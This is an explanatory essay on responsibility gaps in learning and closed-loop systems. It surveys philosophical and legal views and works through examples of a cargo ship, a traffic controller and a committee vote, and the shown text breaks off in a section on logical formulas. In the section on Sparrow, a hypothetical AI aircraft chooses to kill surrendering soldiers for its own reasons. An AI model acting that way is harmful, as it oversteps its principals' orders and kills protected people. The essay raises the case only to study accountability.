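# Responsibility Gaps and Responsibility Erosion in Autonomous Closed-Loop Systems

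## What responsibility requires and how a closed-loop system works

A responsibility gap arises when it seems someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004, writing about learning machines. Responsibility erosion is the gradual loss, during normal operation, of people's ability to understand, override and answer for what a system does. Writers on both problems worry most about closed-loop systems, whose actions change the situation they next sense or learn from. Examples include a program that times a city's traffic signals and one that ranks posts on a social network and adapts to what people click.

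Such a system can do harm even when nobody broke a rule and each step looked reasonable to the people who approved it. Some writers conclude that nobody is responsible for such harm, and others reply that someone always is. They do not always mean the same thing by "responsible".

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A toddler who pulls at a tablecloth and breaks the plates has caused the damage but isn't to blame for it. The same can be true of adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Culpability, which means deserving blame for a wrong, requires more than causing harm. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages is culpable.

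Accountability is the duty to explain and justify what happened to those entitled to ask, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The treasurer of a tennis club has to account for an empty cash box even if a burglar emptied it. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it may also hold without fault. If a bakery's driver carelessly dents a parked car on his round, the bakery has to pay for the damage even though its owner did nothing wrong. All four of these kinds of responsibility concern something that has already happened. A forward-looking duty applies even when nothing has gone wrong, as when a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers throughout a shift in which nobody gets into trouble.

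People easily confuse one meaning of responsibility with another. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, cite NHS England guidance that investigators of patient safety incidents should avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame and liability. They think this worry is overstated, since investigators who cannot talk about causes cannot learn much from an accident. Authors also use different terms. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for what most people would call culpability, and "attributability" for being the author of an event, which means that others may reasonably ask for one's reasons.

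### The control and knowledge conditions

Most of the argument about responsibility gaps is about culpability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for deserving praise or blame.

One condition for responsibility is control, which means that the person could have influenced what happened. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much influence this takes. A common view is that the person must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against that view in 1969 with a story about Jones, who is considering some action while another man, Black, is ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones does it without Black's intervention. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he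 acted for his own reasons. For practical purposes, Porter and colleagues use a simpler test, which is whether the person could practically have chosen not to be a cause and was not, for instance, under duress.

The other is the knowledge condition: the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. The encyclopedia works through the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. For John to deserve blame, it seems, he must have been aware of four things:

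- what he was doing (starting a treadmill with someone on it, as opposed to switching on a light);
- that it was wrong, or had the features that made it wrong;
- what could follow from it;
- that he had some other course open to him.

Philosophers disagree about every item on this list, but the disagreement over consequences matters most for complex systems. Some require John to have foreseen the exact kind of injury that occurred, while others require only that he foresaw harm to someone. In a large system, almost everybody foresees an accident in the looser sense, but almost nobody does in the stricter sense.

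Philosophers disagree about when a person "should have known" something. Suppose John took the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the booklet that explained it. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person when it is their own fault. Volitionists argue that John's ignorance is his fault only if he threw the booklet away knowing that he might be leaving himself ignorant of something important. If he did not know that either, they have to trace his ignorance to an earlier act, and they may never find one that he did knowingly. Volitionists accept that much ordinary blame is then unjustified. Under the more usual standard, reasonable foreseeability, what matters is what the person could have anticipated, even if they did not anticipate it.

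### Who is responsible for what

"Who is responsible?" is rarely a single question, because responsibility has several meanings and two conditions. Porter and colleagues rewrite the question as a sentence with three slots, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and list what can fill each. The actor may be an AI-based system, an individual or an institution. "Is responsible for" may refer to causation, to a role (the tasks and duties that come with a position, like the lifeguard's), to legal liability or to moral responsibility. The occurrence may be a decision, action or omission by a person or institution, the machine's counterpart to one of these (which the paper marks with an asterisk), or a consequence such as a collision or a death.

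They rule out some combinations: an AI-based system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot be liable or morally responsible, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. For the remaining combinations, they set out which meanings of responsibility presuppose others. They define a cause as any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, so most events have many causes. An actor who was not a cause is neither liable nor morally responsible, although an employer's liability for an employee's wrong, as with the bakery, complicates this. Liability also requires a legal duty, and culpability requires a failure to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. None of these conditions is sufficient alone, so identifying a cause, or the person whose job it was, does not settle who is liable or morally responsible.

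Their worked example is a fictitious accident at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it is heading for another vessel. Before he can act, the link fails. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, its software fails to classify the obstacle in time, and several of the other vessel's crew die in the collision. The operator's failure to send a steering signal is not morally attributable to him, because he could not have sent one with the link down. If he could have warned the other crew and did not, that omission may be attributable to him. The ship's owner could have had the cameras properly maintained and could probably foresee what might happen if they were neglected. The manufacturer judged the collision-avoidance system safe to install, but it is unclear whether it could have foreseen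 that the software's inability to classify every obstacle was serious enough to cause deaths.

Who is responsible depends a good deal on how one describes the occurrence. An earlier version of the paper, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), notes that someone may be responsible for acting on a radiography system's diagnosis but not for the threshold at which the system classes an image as high-risk. If the occurrence is as broad as "the safety of the system", it is hard to name anyone responsible.

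### Feedback, concurrency and irreversibility

The ship had one bad day. A closed loop runs for months or years, and its past actions keep coming back to it as inputs. A thermostat is the simplest case: it switches on the heating, the room warms, and the next reading reflects what the thermostat did. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, describes a wider loop around AI systems in use. Their outputs change how people and organisations behave, this behaviour changes the data and the working rules, and the system adapts in turn through learning, tuning or new procedures. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) puts the loop into an equation:

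$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the whole system at time $t$, including the model's parameters and data, the interface, and the behaviour of the people and organisations around them. The term $u_t$ represents interventions by the people in charge, and $w_t$ represents outside disturbances. Each state depends on the one before, so the side effects of one period become part of the starting point for the next. The people in charge see only $y_t = h(x_t) + v_t$, a set of indicators that reflects part of the state, with an error term $v_t$. The equation is a conceptual sketch and isn't based on measurements of a real system, but it shows how much can change without appearing in the indicators.

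Feedback mainly weakens the knowledge condition. Before release, engineers test a system in a world it has not yet acted on, and once it has been running for a while, their data partly record its own past behaviour. If the system also learns in use, engineers lose some control over it too. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes control over what a system can do from control over how it does it. For a self-driving car, the first includes developing the ability to overtake, and the second includes understanding how the car will use that ability. Learning in use weakens both kinds of control, because the system's abilities may change after release and engineers find it increasingly difficult to follow how it gets from input to output. They may even struggle to tell a design error from a learning error.

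Concurrency means that several processes or agents act at the same time on the same situation. For example, if two cooks each add the full amount of salt in the recipe to the same soup, it will be too salty to eat, even though either cook alone would have made a good soup. Concurrency mainly weakens the control condition, because what one party can bring about depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. It also weakens the knowledge condition if each party sees only its own actions.

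Small steps can also add up. Basir, who represents such systems as Petri nets (diagrams with counters that move as events occur), argues that a system may satisfy every local constraint and still reach an unacceptable state. The soup example shows that this is possible. Basir also makes the stronger claim that harm in closed loops rarely comes from a single bad decision, which would take a count of real cases to support.

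An action is irreversible if the system cannot undo its effects, even if someone else can. A robot vacuum cleaner that falls down the stairs cannot climb back up, although its owner can carry it. *Avoid One's Doom* (Aguirre-Samboní, Haar and colleagues, 2022) studies irreversible choices in concurrent systems and gives an algorithm for finding cliff-edges, which are points from which every possible continuation ends in an outcome that the analyst has classed as fatal. A system may reach a cliff-edge before anything bad has happened, like a canoeist who has drifted too close to a waterfall to escape it.

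Irreversibility removes control at a definite moment, which may come well before the harm. After that moment, no one can change the outcome, however much they learn. A person can be culpable only if they had a chance to act earlier, when there may have been little sign of the coming harm.

### The delayed ambulance

This invented example has all three features. A city buys a learning controller for its traffic signals, with the target of lowering the average wait at junctions. Every month the city's engineers retrain it on recent traffic counts, which reflect its own earlier timings. Over a year it gives longer and longer green phases to one avenue, the direct route to the hospital, because traffic there keeps growing. Part of the growth comes from a navigation app, which rates the avenue as fast and sends drivers down it. The extra cars raise the counts, and the next version of the controller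 lengthens the green again.

The control room once had three operators who could clear a route for an emergency vehicle by manually turning a run of signals green. As long as they did this, ambulances got through and the monthly figures showed no delays. Managers cut the operators one at a time until none were left. Before each cut, average waits had fallen and no ambulance had been late.

One evening a bridge closes, and the app reroutes several hundred drivers onto the avenue while the controller is still sending traffic there. The avenue fills from end to end. An ambulance carrying a patient turns into it and is stuck between two junctions for nine minutes. An operator could have cleared the way in the minutes before the turn, but once the ambulance was in the queue, changing the signals would not have helped. The patient dies. Her doctors judge that she would probably have lived if she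 had reached the hospital on time.

Every step was approved and met its target. The controller passed the city's acceptance test, and each new version produced shorter average waiting times than the one before. The app shortened its users' journeys. The staffing cuts saved as much money as planned.

| Actor | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor of the controller | That the controller would go on changing after the sale. It did not know that the city would remove the operators. | Before the sale, build in priority for emergency vehicles or limit how far retraining could shift the timings. After it, only advise. |
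| The city's engineers | That the traffic counts partly reflected the controller's own earlier timings. They had no data on the app's rerouting. | Reject or postpone a new version, or first test it on a jammed avenue. |
| The manager who signed the staffing cuts | That nobody but the operators could clear a route by hand. He did not follow how the signal timings had changed. | Keep one operator on duty, or order a trial before the last cut. |
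| The app company | That its advice moved traffic in bulk. It had neither the signal timings nor the positions of ambulances. | Spread drivers over several routes, or offer the city its rerouting data, which the city had never requested. |
| The controller | Its inputs were queue counts, in which an ambulance was one more vehicle. | Lengthen or shorten green phases within fixed limits. |

The case contains several of what Porter and colleagues call occurrences, and responsibility may differ from one to the next. The manager decided to empty the control room. The engineers released the version of the controller that was running that evening. The app company's software sent the drivers to the avenue. The patient's death is another occurrence, which resulted from all of these together, and the dispute is over whether anyone had enough control and knowledge to be culpable for it.

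## The view that learning machines leave no one to blame

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias uses a candle to explain how control over a product passes from one person to another. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer expects that. The manufacturer of a machine tells the operator, usually in a manual, what the machine will do. An operator who then switches it on accepts responsibility for what the manual describes, and the manufacturer stays responsible for anything else.

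Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when a machine goes on learning after its sale. His argument has seven steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer has this control.
3. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation.
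4. Often nobody can make up for this by supervising the machine, because it works too fast, has better information than any supervisor, or serves places where no expert is available.
5. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control.
6. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.
7. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It therefore faces a responsibility gap.

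Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion covers liability as well as culpability. He accepts that some harms have no culprit even without learning machines. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. He holds that nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases ever more common.

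One of Matthias's own cases is a set of lifts in an office tower, whose software adjusts itself to the building's traffic to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the software has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented that wait. A mathematician may be able to prove that average waits will eventually reach a minimum, but such a proof would not rule out a long wait for one passenger on one afternoon. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he regards that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

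### How the programmer loses control

Matthias supports the claim about prediction by reviewing the main ways of building software, and finds that each gives the programmer less control than the last. In conventional programming, the programmer writes every instruction. She can inspect the program at any time, explain how it works and find the line that caused an error, so she is responsible for every error. A practitioner in *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on the views of people who work with AI, makes the same contrast. In traditional software, the practitioner says, it may be clear that line 300 of a file caused the problem, but AI systems are probabilistic and their problems can seldom be traced to a single line.

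An expert system stores knowledge as written rules, such as a list of symptoms and causes for diagnosing a faulty engine, and a search routine selects which rules to apply and when. The programmer therefore no longer controls the order of the steps. Matthias does not consider this a serious loss, because the programmer can still read and correct the rules.

A neural network has no such rules. It learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, and what it learns is distributed across all of them. The programmer can no longer read what the network has learned or look up what it has missed. She can only infer what it has learned from its answers to test cases. Testing is much less useful with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results. The lifts have to learn while they carry passengers, because traffic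 changes when, for example, a week-long conference on one floor starts or ends, so the network in use is not quite the one that passed the test. Its designer also has to let it make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error.

Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, a computer generates many random strings of left and right turns, discards those that keep running into walls, and recombines the better ones until one reaches the exit. The designer does not write the solution, but she decides what the strings can contain and what they mean. In genetic programming, whole programs evolve this way, and Matthias thinks she loses even this limited control. His last case is autonomous agents, which act where their designer cannot watch them. A program that crawls the web or a vehicle on another planet may go wrong long before she hears of it, and by then she may be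 unable to step in.

These losses differ in kind and do not always occur together. Someone may have written every line of a web crawler by hand, and engineers can freeze a program that evolved by genetic methods and test it for as long as they like. A system that learns in use, however, keeps changing after it has been tested.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers a machine that does wrong on purpose, unlike Matthias's lifts and rovers, which make mistakes. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It kills the soldiers for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should face that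 charge when a machine does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. Sparrow gives more weight to the fact that a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

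The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow accepts that the same might hold for an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" meant only that it was unpredictable. But he has in mind a weapon that chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its decisions.

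The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, and this might satisfy a desire for revenge. It would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and if they would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If one did, people would have to mourn its death as they would a human soldier's, and armies could no longer avoid risking soldiers by sending it to war instead. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. In *No One to Blame*, an AI strategy adviser doubts that it makes much sense to punish a machine that nobody can rehabilitate.

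Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the commander does not control what the child does and cannot answer for all of it. Yet children do not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. This problem remains even when the child is reliable, and sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb. Sparrow expects robots to become like child soldiers in this respect and remain so for the foreseeable future. An army could still decide that the officer must answer for the robot, but it would then risk punishing him for something outside his control. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths it causes, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

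This conclusion applies to far fewer machines than Matthias's. Sparrow considered the weapons of 2007 comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and a program that times traffic signals has nothing like the beliefs and purposes he imagines. An AI regulation researcher in *No One to Blame* thinks that talk of autonomous, conscious systems does damage because it distracts people from harms already happening.

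### The retribution gap

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) turns from weapons to everyday robots such as self-driving cars. Danaher distinguishes between two things an accident victim may want, compensation and retribution (the punishment of someone who deserves it). Negligence law may not provide compensation if nobody could have foreseen the injury, but legislators can make manufacturers pay regardless of fault or set up an insurance fund. Danaher argues that retribution will be much harder to provide.

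People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit. Danaher cites experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, which suggest that people base punishment more on how blameworthy the offender is than on how well the punishment deters. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to blame the robots or their makers. But robots probably lack the mental capacities that culpability requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent. Even if the makers deserve some blame, a large team shares it, and no one's share matches the gravity of a death. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for this mismatch between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it.

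Danaher anticipates the objection that people who believe in retribution want the guilty to suffer, and if nobody is guilty, no guilty person has escaped. He agrees, but he expects the frustrated desire for retribution to cause harm. The public may settle on a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that cannot find a culprit. It may also become more open to systems of punishment that aim to reduce harm, which opponents of retribution would welcome.

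One way to close the gap would be to make senior managers answer for their company's robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns that this could be unjust. He gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, even though communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing.

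*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), a reply to Danaher, questions the intuitions behind the desire to punish. It uses a debunking argument, which casts doubt on a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Such an argument might show that nobody should act on the desire to punish, but it would not make the desire go away, so Danaher could still be right about scapegoats.

### Why Danaher welcomes some gaps

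A responsibility gap may sometimes spare people a burden. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses choices in which two moral obligations conflict and a person must sacrifice one. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients faces such a choice. She may persuade herself that it was not really tragic, decide and live with the guilt, or pass the decision to someone else, who then has to live with it. If she passes it to a machine, nobody has to live with the guilt, because present-day machines feel no distress. But she gets this relief only if other people do not trace the decision back to her, so Danaher thinks they should sometimes leave the gap open.

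Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take account of the values in conflict. He also answers the philosopher Di Nucci, who holds that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide a budget among treatments, Di Nucci thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that arguably no one should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.

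That last reply is hard to reconcile with his case for machines. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, a doctor who makes that choice herself doesn't deserve it either. The machine would then usefully protect her from guilt and unfair criticism, but it would not remove any deserved blame. Few others welcome the gaps. Gogoshin, a philosopher who accepts that they exist and does not regard them as a problem, says that almost everyone in the debate assumes moral responsibility is vital to a meaningful life and a working society.

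### Four gaps in place of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one problem among several. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability gap | Anyone whom others can legitimately blame for a harm | A crash involving an automated car, which no individual could have predicted or prevented |
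| Moral accountability gap | People's ability to understand what they and others did, and to explain it to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she made with an AI system |
| Public accountability gap | An explanation that citizens can get for the decisions of public bodies | A government that relies on a private company's system, which outsiders cannot easily examine |
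| Active responsibility gap | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits of a product |

Active responsibility is a forward-looking duty, like the lifeguard's, so a gap in it can exist before any harm has occurred.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace these gaps to several causes. Bureaucracies and companies can also do harm for which no individual is to blame, so a culpability gap does not require a learning machine. Machine learning adds behaviour that is hard to foresee and explain. Accountability gaps may also come from trade secrets and outsourcing. An active responsibility gap may come from a manager's education, if it has left her sincerely believing that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern.

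Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject both what they call Matthias's "fatalism", the view that the gap is new and intractable, and "deflationism", the view that it is neither new nor a problem. Deflationists point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, whereas it is still disputed whether anyone can set such standards for AI. They propose designing for meaningful human control. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses their terms to divide the debate into fatalists and deflationists, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies their four gaps to technologies for managing disasters.

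The delayed ambulance most clearly shows an active responsibility gap, because after the last operator left, nobody treated keeping a route clear as their job. If the patient's family ask the city why the avenue was full, there is also a public accountability gap, because the app company holds part of the answer. Matthias's argument also implies a culpability gap, but the case for it is weaker because the engineers could have rejected any of the monthly versions.

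### Whether unpredictability makes blame unfair

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher all rely on the premise that people cannot fairly be blamed for what a machine does if they could not predict it. This is plausible, because blame requires knowledge and control, and someone who cannot tell what a machine will do seems to lack both. Yet people are often to blame for outcomes they could not predict in detail. Sparrow's artillery officer does not know where each shell will land, but he knows enough about the risk to be blamed for the harm.

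Matthias considers this kind of knowledge in a footnote, using the example that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But the statistic does help, because a manufacturer who knows how often its lifts fail can decide whether they are fit to sell, and would be to blame for selling them if they failed dangerously often. Unpredictability removes blame altogether only if it extends to the kind of harm and how likely it is, and critics of the responsibility gap reply that the kind of harm is usually foreseeable.

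Learning during operation strengthens the premise because it makes the risk itself harder to estimate. A manufacturer can measure how often a fixed system fails before selling it, and is at fault if it doesn't. If the system keeps learning, those measurements describe an earlier version. How it changes depends on users and surroundings the manufacturer may never have seen and, in a closed loop like the city's, on the system's own effects.

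Even so, someone decided that the system would learn, how far its settings could move, and how often to check them. People can make these decisions carelessly, and being unable to predict what the machine would do on a given day does not excuse them. The premise that no one is to blame is strongest where they set sensible limits, kept checking, and still had no sign of the danger.

Some recent writers still defend the premise, or something close to it, for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because the agent is not a legal person and its developer cannot predict its behaviour. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a gap could also arise when an autonomous AI has no human operator and no identifiable owner. It proposes letting the state and third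 parties hold the AI itself accountable when no owner can be found, although Sparrow would presumably deny that this could count as punishment.

Others accept this description of the machines but reject the conclusion. Kiener (2025) grants that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, but denies that "responsibility gap" is the right name for the problem. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate repeats an older one about how much responsibility has to do with reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* keeps the idea of a gap but places it in a long chain of decisions, from design and data through testing and use to the law, in which no single decision deserves the blame.

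## The view that many agents acting together leave no one responsible

Matthias's argument depends on a machine that learns, but a responsibility void can arise without one. In a void, several agents produce an outcome together and none of them is individually responsible for it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) separates two problems. In the first, the agent that did the harm lacks moral agency, as a child, an animal or a computer program may. In the second, every agent may be a competent adult, but the group decides in a way that leaves no single member responsible for the result. If voids are real, no one would be responsible for some harms even if engineers replaced every learning system with a program that anyone could read and predict.

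### The problem of many hands

The idea comes from the study of government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named the problem of "many hands" in the modern state, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted willingly, so he did not conclude that no one is responsible.

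The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, and she and her colleagues later revisited her argument for machine learning (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022). Many hands was one of four barriers to accountability she described. The others were the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, which lets developers excuse errors in their software; the habit of blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent; and companies' practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. Only the problem of many hands gives a reason to think that there may be nobody to blame. The other barriers are excuses and legal privileges, which a society could refuse to accept.

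In a milder form of the problem, several people are at fault, but their faults seem too small to account for the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible case. Individuals were responsible for the crash and its effects, but on leading theories their joint responsibility does not cover all the harm, and people still want someone to apologise or face a sanction. Danaher found the same mismatch between fault and harm in large engineering teams.

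### Harmless acts that add up to harm

The view that no one is responsible is easiest to believe when no one did anything wrong. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers networks of people, programs and mixed teams whose individual acts are morally neutral or negligible but together cause good or evil. He calls the result a distributed moral action. Other writers use the broader term distributed agency for action produced by a network of people and machines rather than by any single member.

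Floridi explains why ordinary ethics tends to miss such cases. Suppose Alice means to do one thing and Bob means to do another, and the two acts together cause a harm. It does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause the harm. An ethics that evaluates only intentional acts will find nothing to evaluate here, although somebody is worse off. Floridi therefore proposes to start from the person or environment that suffers the effects. His remedy has five steps:

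1. Identify the distributed action that did the harm.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in that network, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct what the network does.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Floridi takes the pattern from the training of neural networks, in which a program passes the error back through the network and adjusts the connections. The third step resembles strict liability, the legal rule that makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for damage even if the operator was not careless. An agent that can show it had no part in the harm escapes responsibility. He also wants the rule announced in advance, so that everyone knows it applies and knows that the others know. People may then restrain themselves and one another, which may prevent the harm.

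He illustrates the proposal with two Dutch court cases. Traffic rules in the Netherlands let two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists in one such case fully responsible, including the two who had been riding lawfully until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. On one river, the law allowed up to three boats to moor side by side outside harbours. When a fourth tied up beside them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, since it was much harder for the others to move.

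These rulings support responsibility without fault less than they first appear to. On Floridi's own account, the court asked who could easily have corrected the situation, which is a question about control, rather than simply holding everyone in the network responsible. The cyclists could also see one another. A public rule works well on people who know who else is in their row, but members of a large network may not know they belong to it. In the ambulance case, for example, the city's engineers had no data on the app's rerouting.

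Floridi accepts that his rule may be unfair to an agent who could not have prevented the harm. He replies that some evils are tragic, and that in other cases announcing the rule publicly partly makes up for the missing intention. He answers the charge that the scheme is unrealistic by saying that people already blame chief executives and prime ministers for mistakes they knew nothing about, and that spreading the responsibility would be less crude. He also admits that careful agents may become too cautious while reckless ones rely on their care, as reckless drivers do on a motorway. Since the rule is meant to prevent harm and not to punish people for bad results, it provides liability and a motive for care, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame for the harm.

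### Asking what each person could have done

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have announced voids too quickly, before working out what each individual contributed. One of their test cases is the tragedy of the commons. Herders share a pasture, and each gains by keeping a large herd whatever the others do, so together they ruin it. No herder controls the outcome, and there is nothing wrong in itself with taking cows to grass. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if and only if three conditions are met:

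- the person's conduct came from an autonomous choice;
- it was a causal factor in the outcome;
- the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Like Porter and colleagues, they count something as a causal factor if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A herder's cows can pass this test even if the pasture would have been ruined without them, because they may belong to a smaller set of herds that was just large enough to ruin it. The herder does not need to have controlled the outcome. The dispute is then about the third condition, and whether a herder with a family to feed could reasonably have kept fewer animals.

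The analysis has two limits that matter for closed loops. Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows what would follow from every combination of actions, and is unsure only about what the others will do. People in a closed loop often lack that knowledge. The analyst also has to decide in advance who counts as a participant. If a neighbour promises to water a plant and forgets, the plant dies because he did not water it, but the Queen of England did not water it either. Braham and van Hees leave the Queen out of the model, which is an easy choice, but it is harder to decide whether to leave out a navigation company.

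The most discussed example of a void involves a committee. In a case from Philip Pettit, which Da Silva discusses, three members of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. They vote separately on three questions, and the pay cut goes ahead if a majority votes yes on each.

| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the measures work? | Can staff bear the loss? | The member's own view of the pay cut |
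|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule imposes it |

The committee imposes a pay cut that every member opposes. If the cut turns out to be a mistake, each member can say that they answered honestly and would have decided the other way. Pettit concludes that the committee is responsible and its members are not, and calls this "the problem of no hands".

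Braham and van Hees answered him in 2011. They argued, as Duijf and Van De Putte report it, that no void arises if members may vote untruthfully. Member A could have said that the measures would not work, which together with B's vote would have stopped the pay cut. This makes A responsible only if lying to a committee counts as a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. It surely does if A could see that an honest vote would lead to deaths. If the stakes were ordinary, most people would hesitate to blame A for telling the truth, and A could fairly add that the fault lay in the voting rule. Duijf and Van De Putte then ask whether voids can exist even when members may lie, and give the exact conditions for a void in committees of this kind.

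A committee can avoid voids, cases in which no one is responsible for the outcome, by letting one person decide. Braham and van Hees (2017) prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of procedures, any other way of ruling out voids allows fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Naumov and Tao reach a similar result for decisions made in several rounds. When everyone can see what the others have done, the procedures without voids are exactly those in which, at some point, one member can settle the matter either way.

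Dividing responsibility among several agents is much less worrying than leaving no one responsible. In the accident at sea that Porter and colleagues describe, the owner may be responsible for the dirty cameras and the manufacturer for the software. The families of the dead would hear several partial explanations and no complete one, but that may be an accurate account of what happened.

### Two factories and a river

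Logicians have made the argument precise enough to check case by case. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count an agent as responsible for a harm if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. When $n$ agents act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did, agent $i$ is responsible if

$$\neg\gamma \;\wedge\; \exists v_i\,\forall v_{i+1}\dots\forall v_n\;\gamma$$

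Here $\gamma$ is the rule the agents must not break, and $v_i$ is what agent $i$ does. The formula means that the agents broke the rule and that, given what the earlier agents had done, agent $i$ had some action that would have kept the rule whatever the later agents did.

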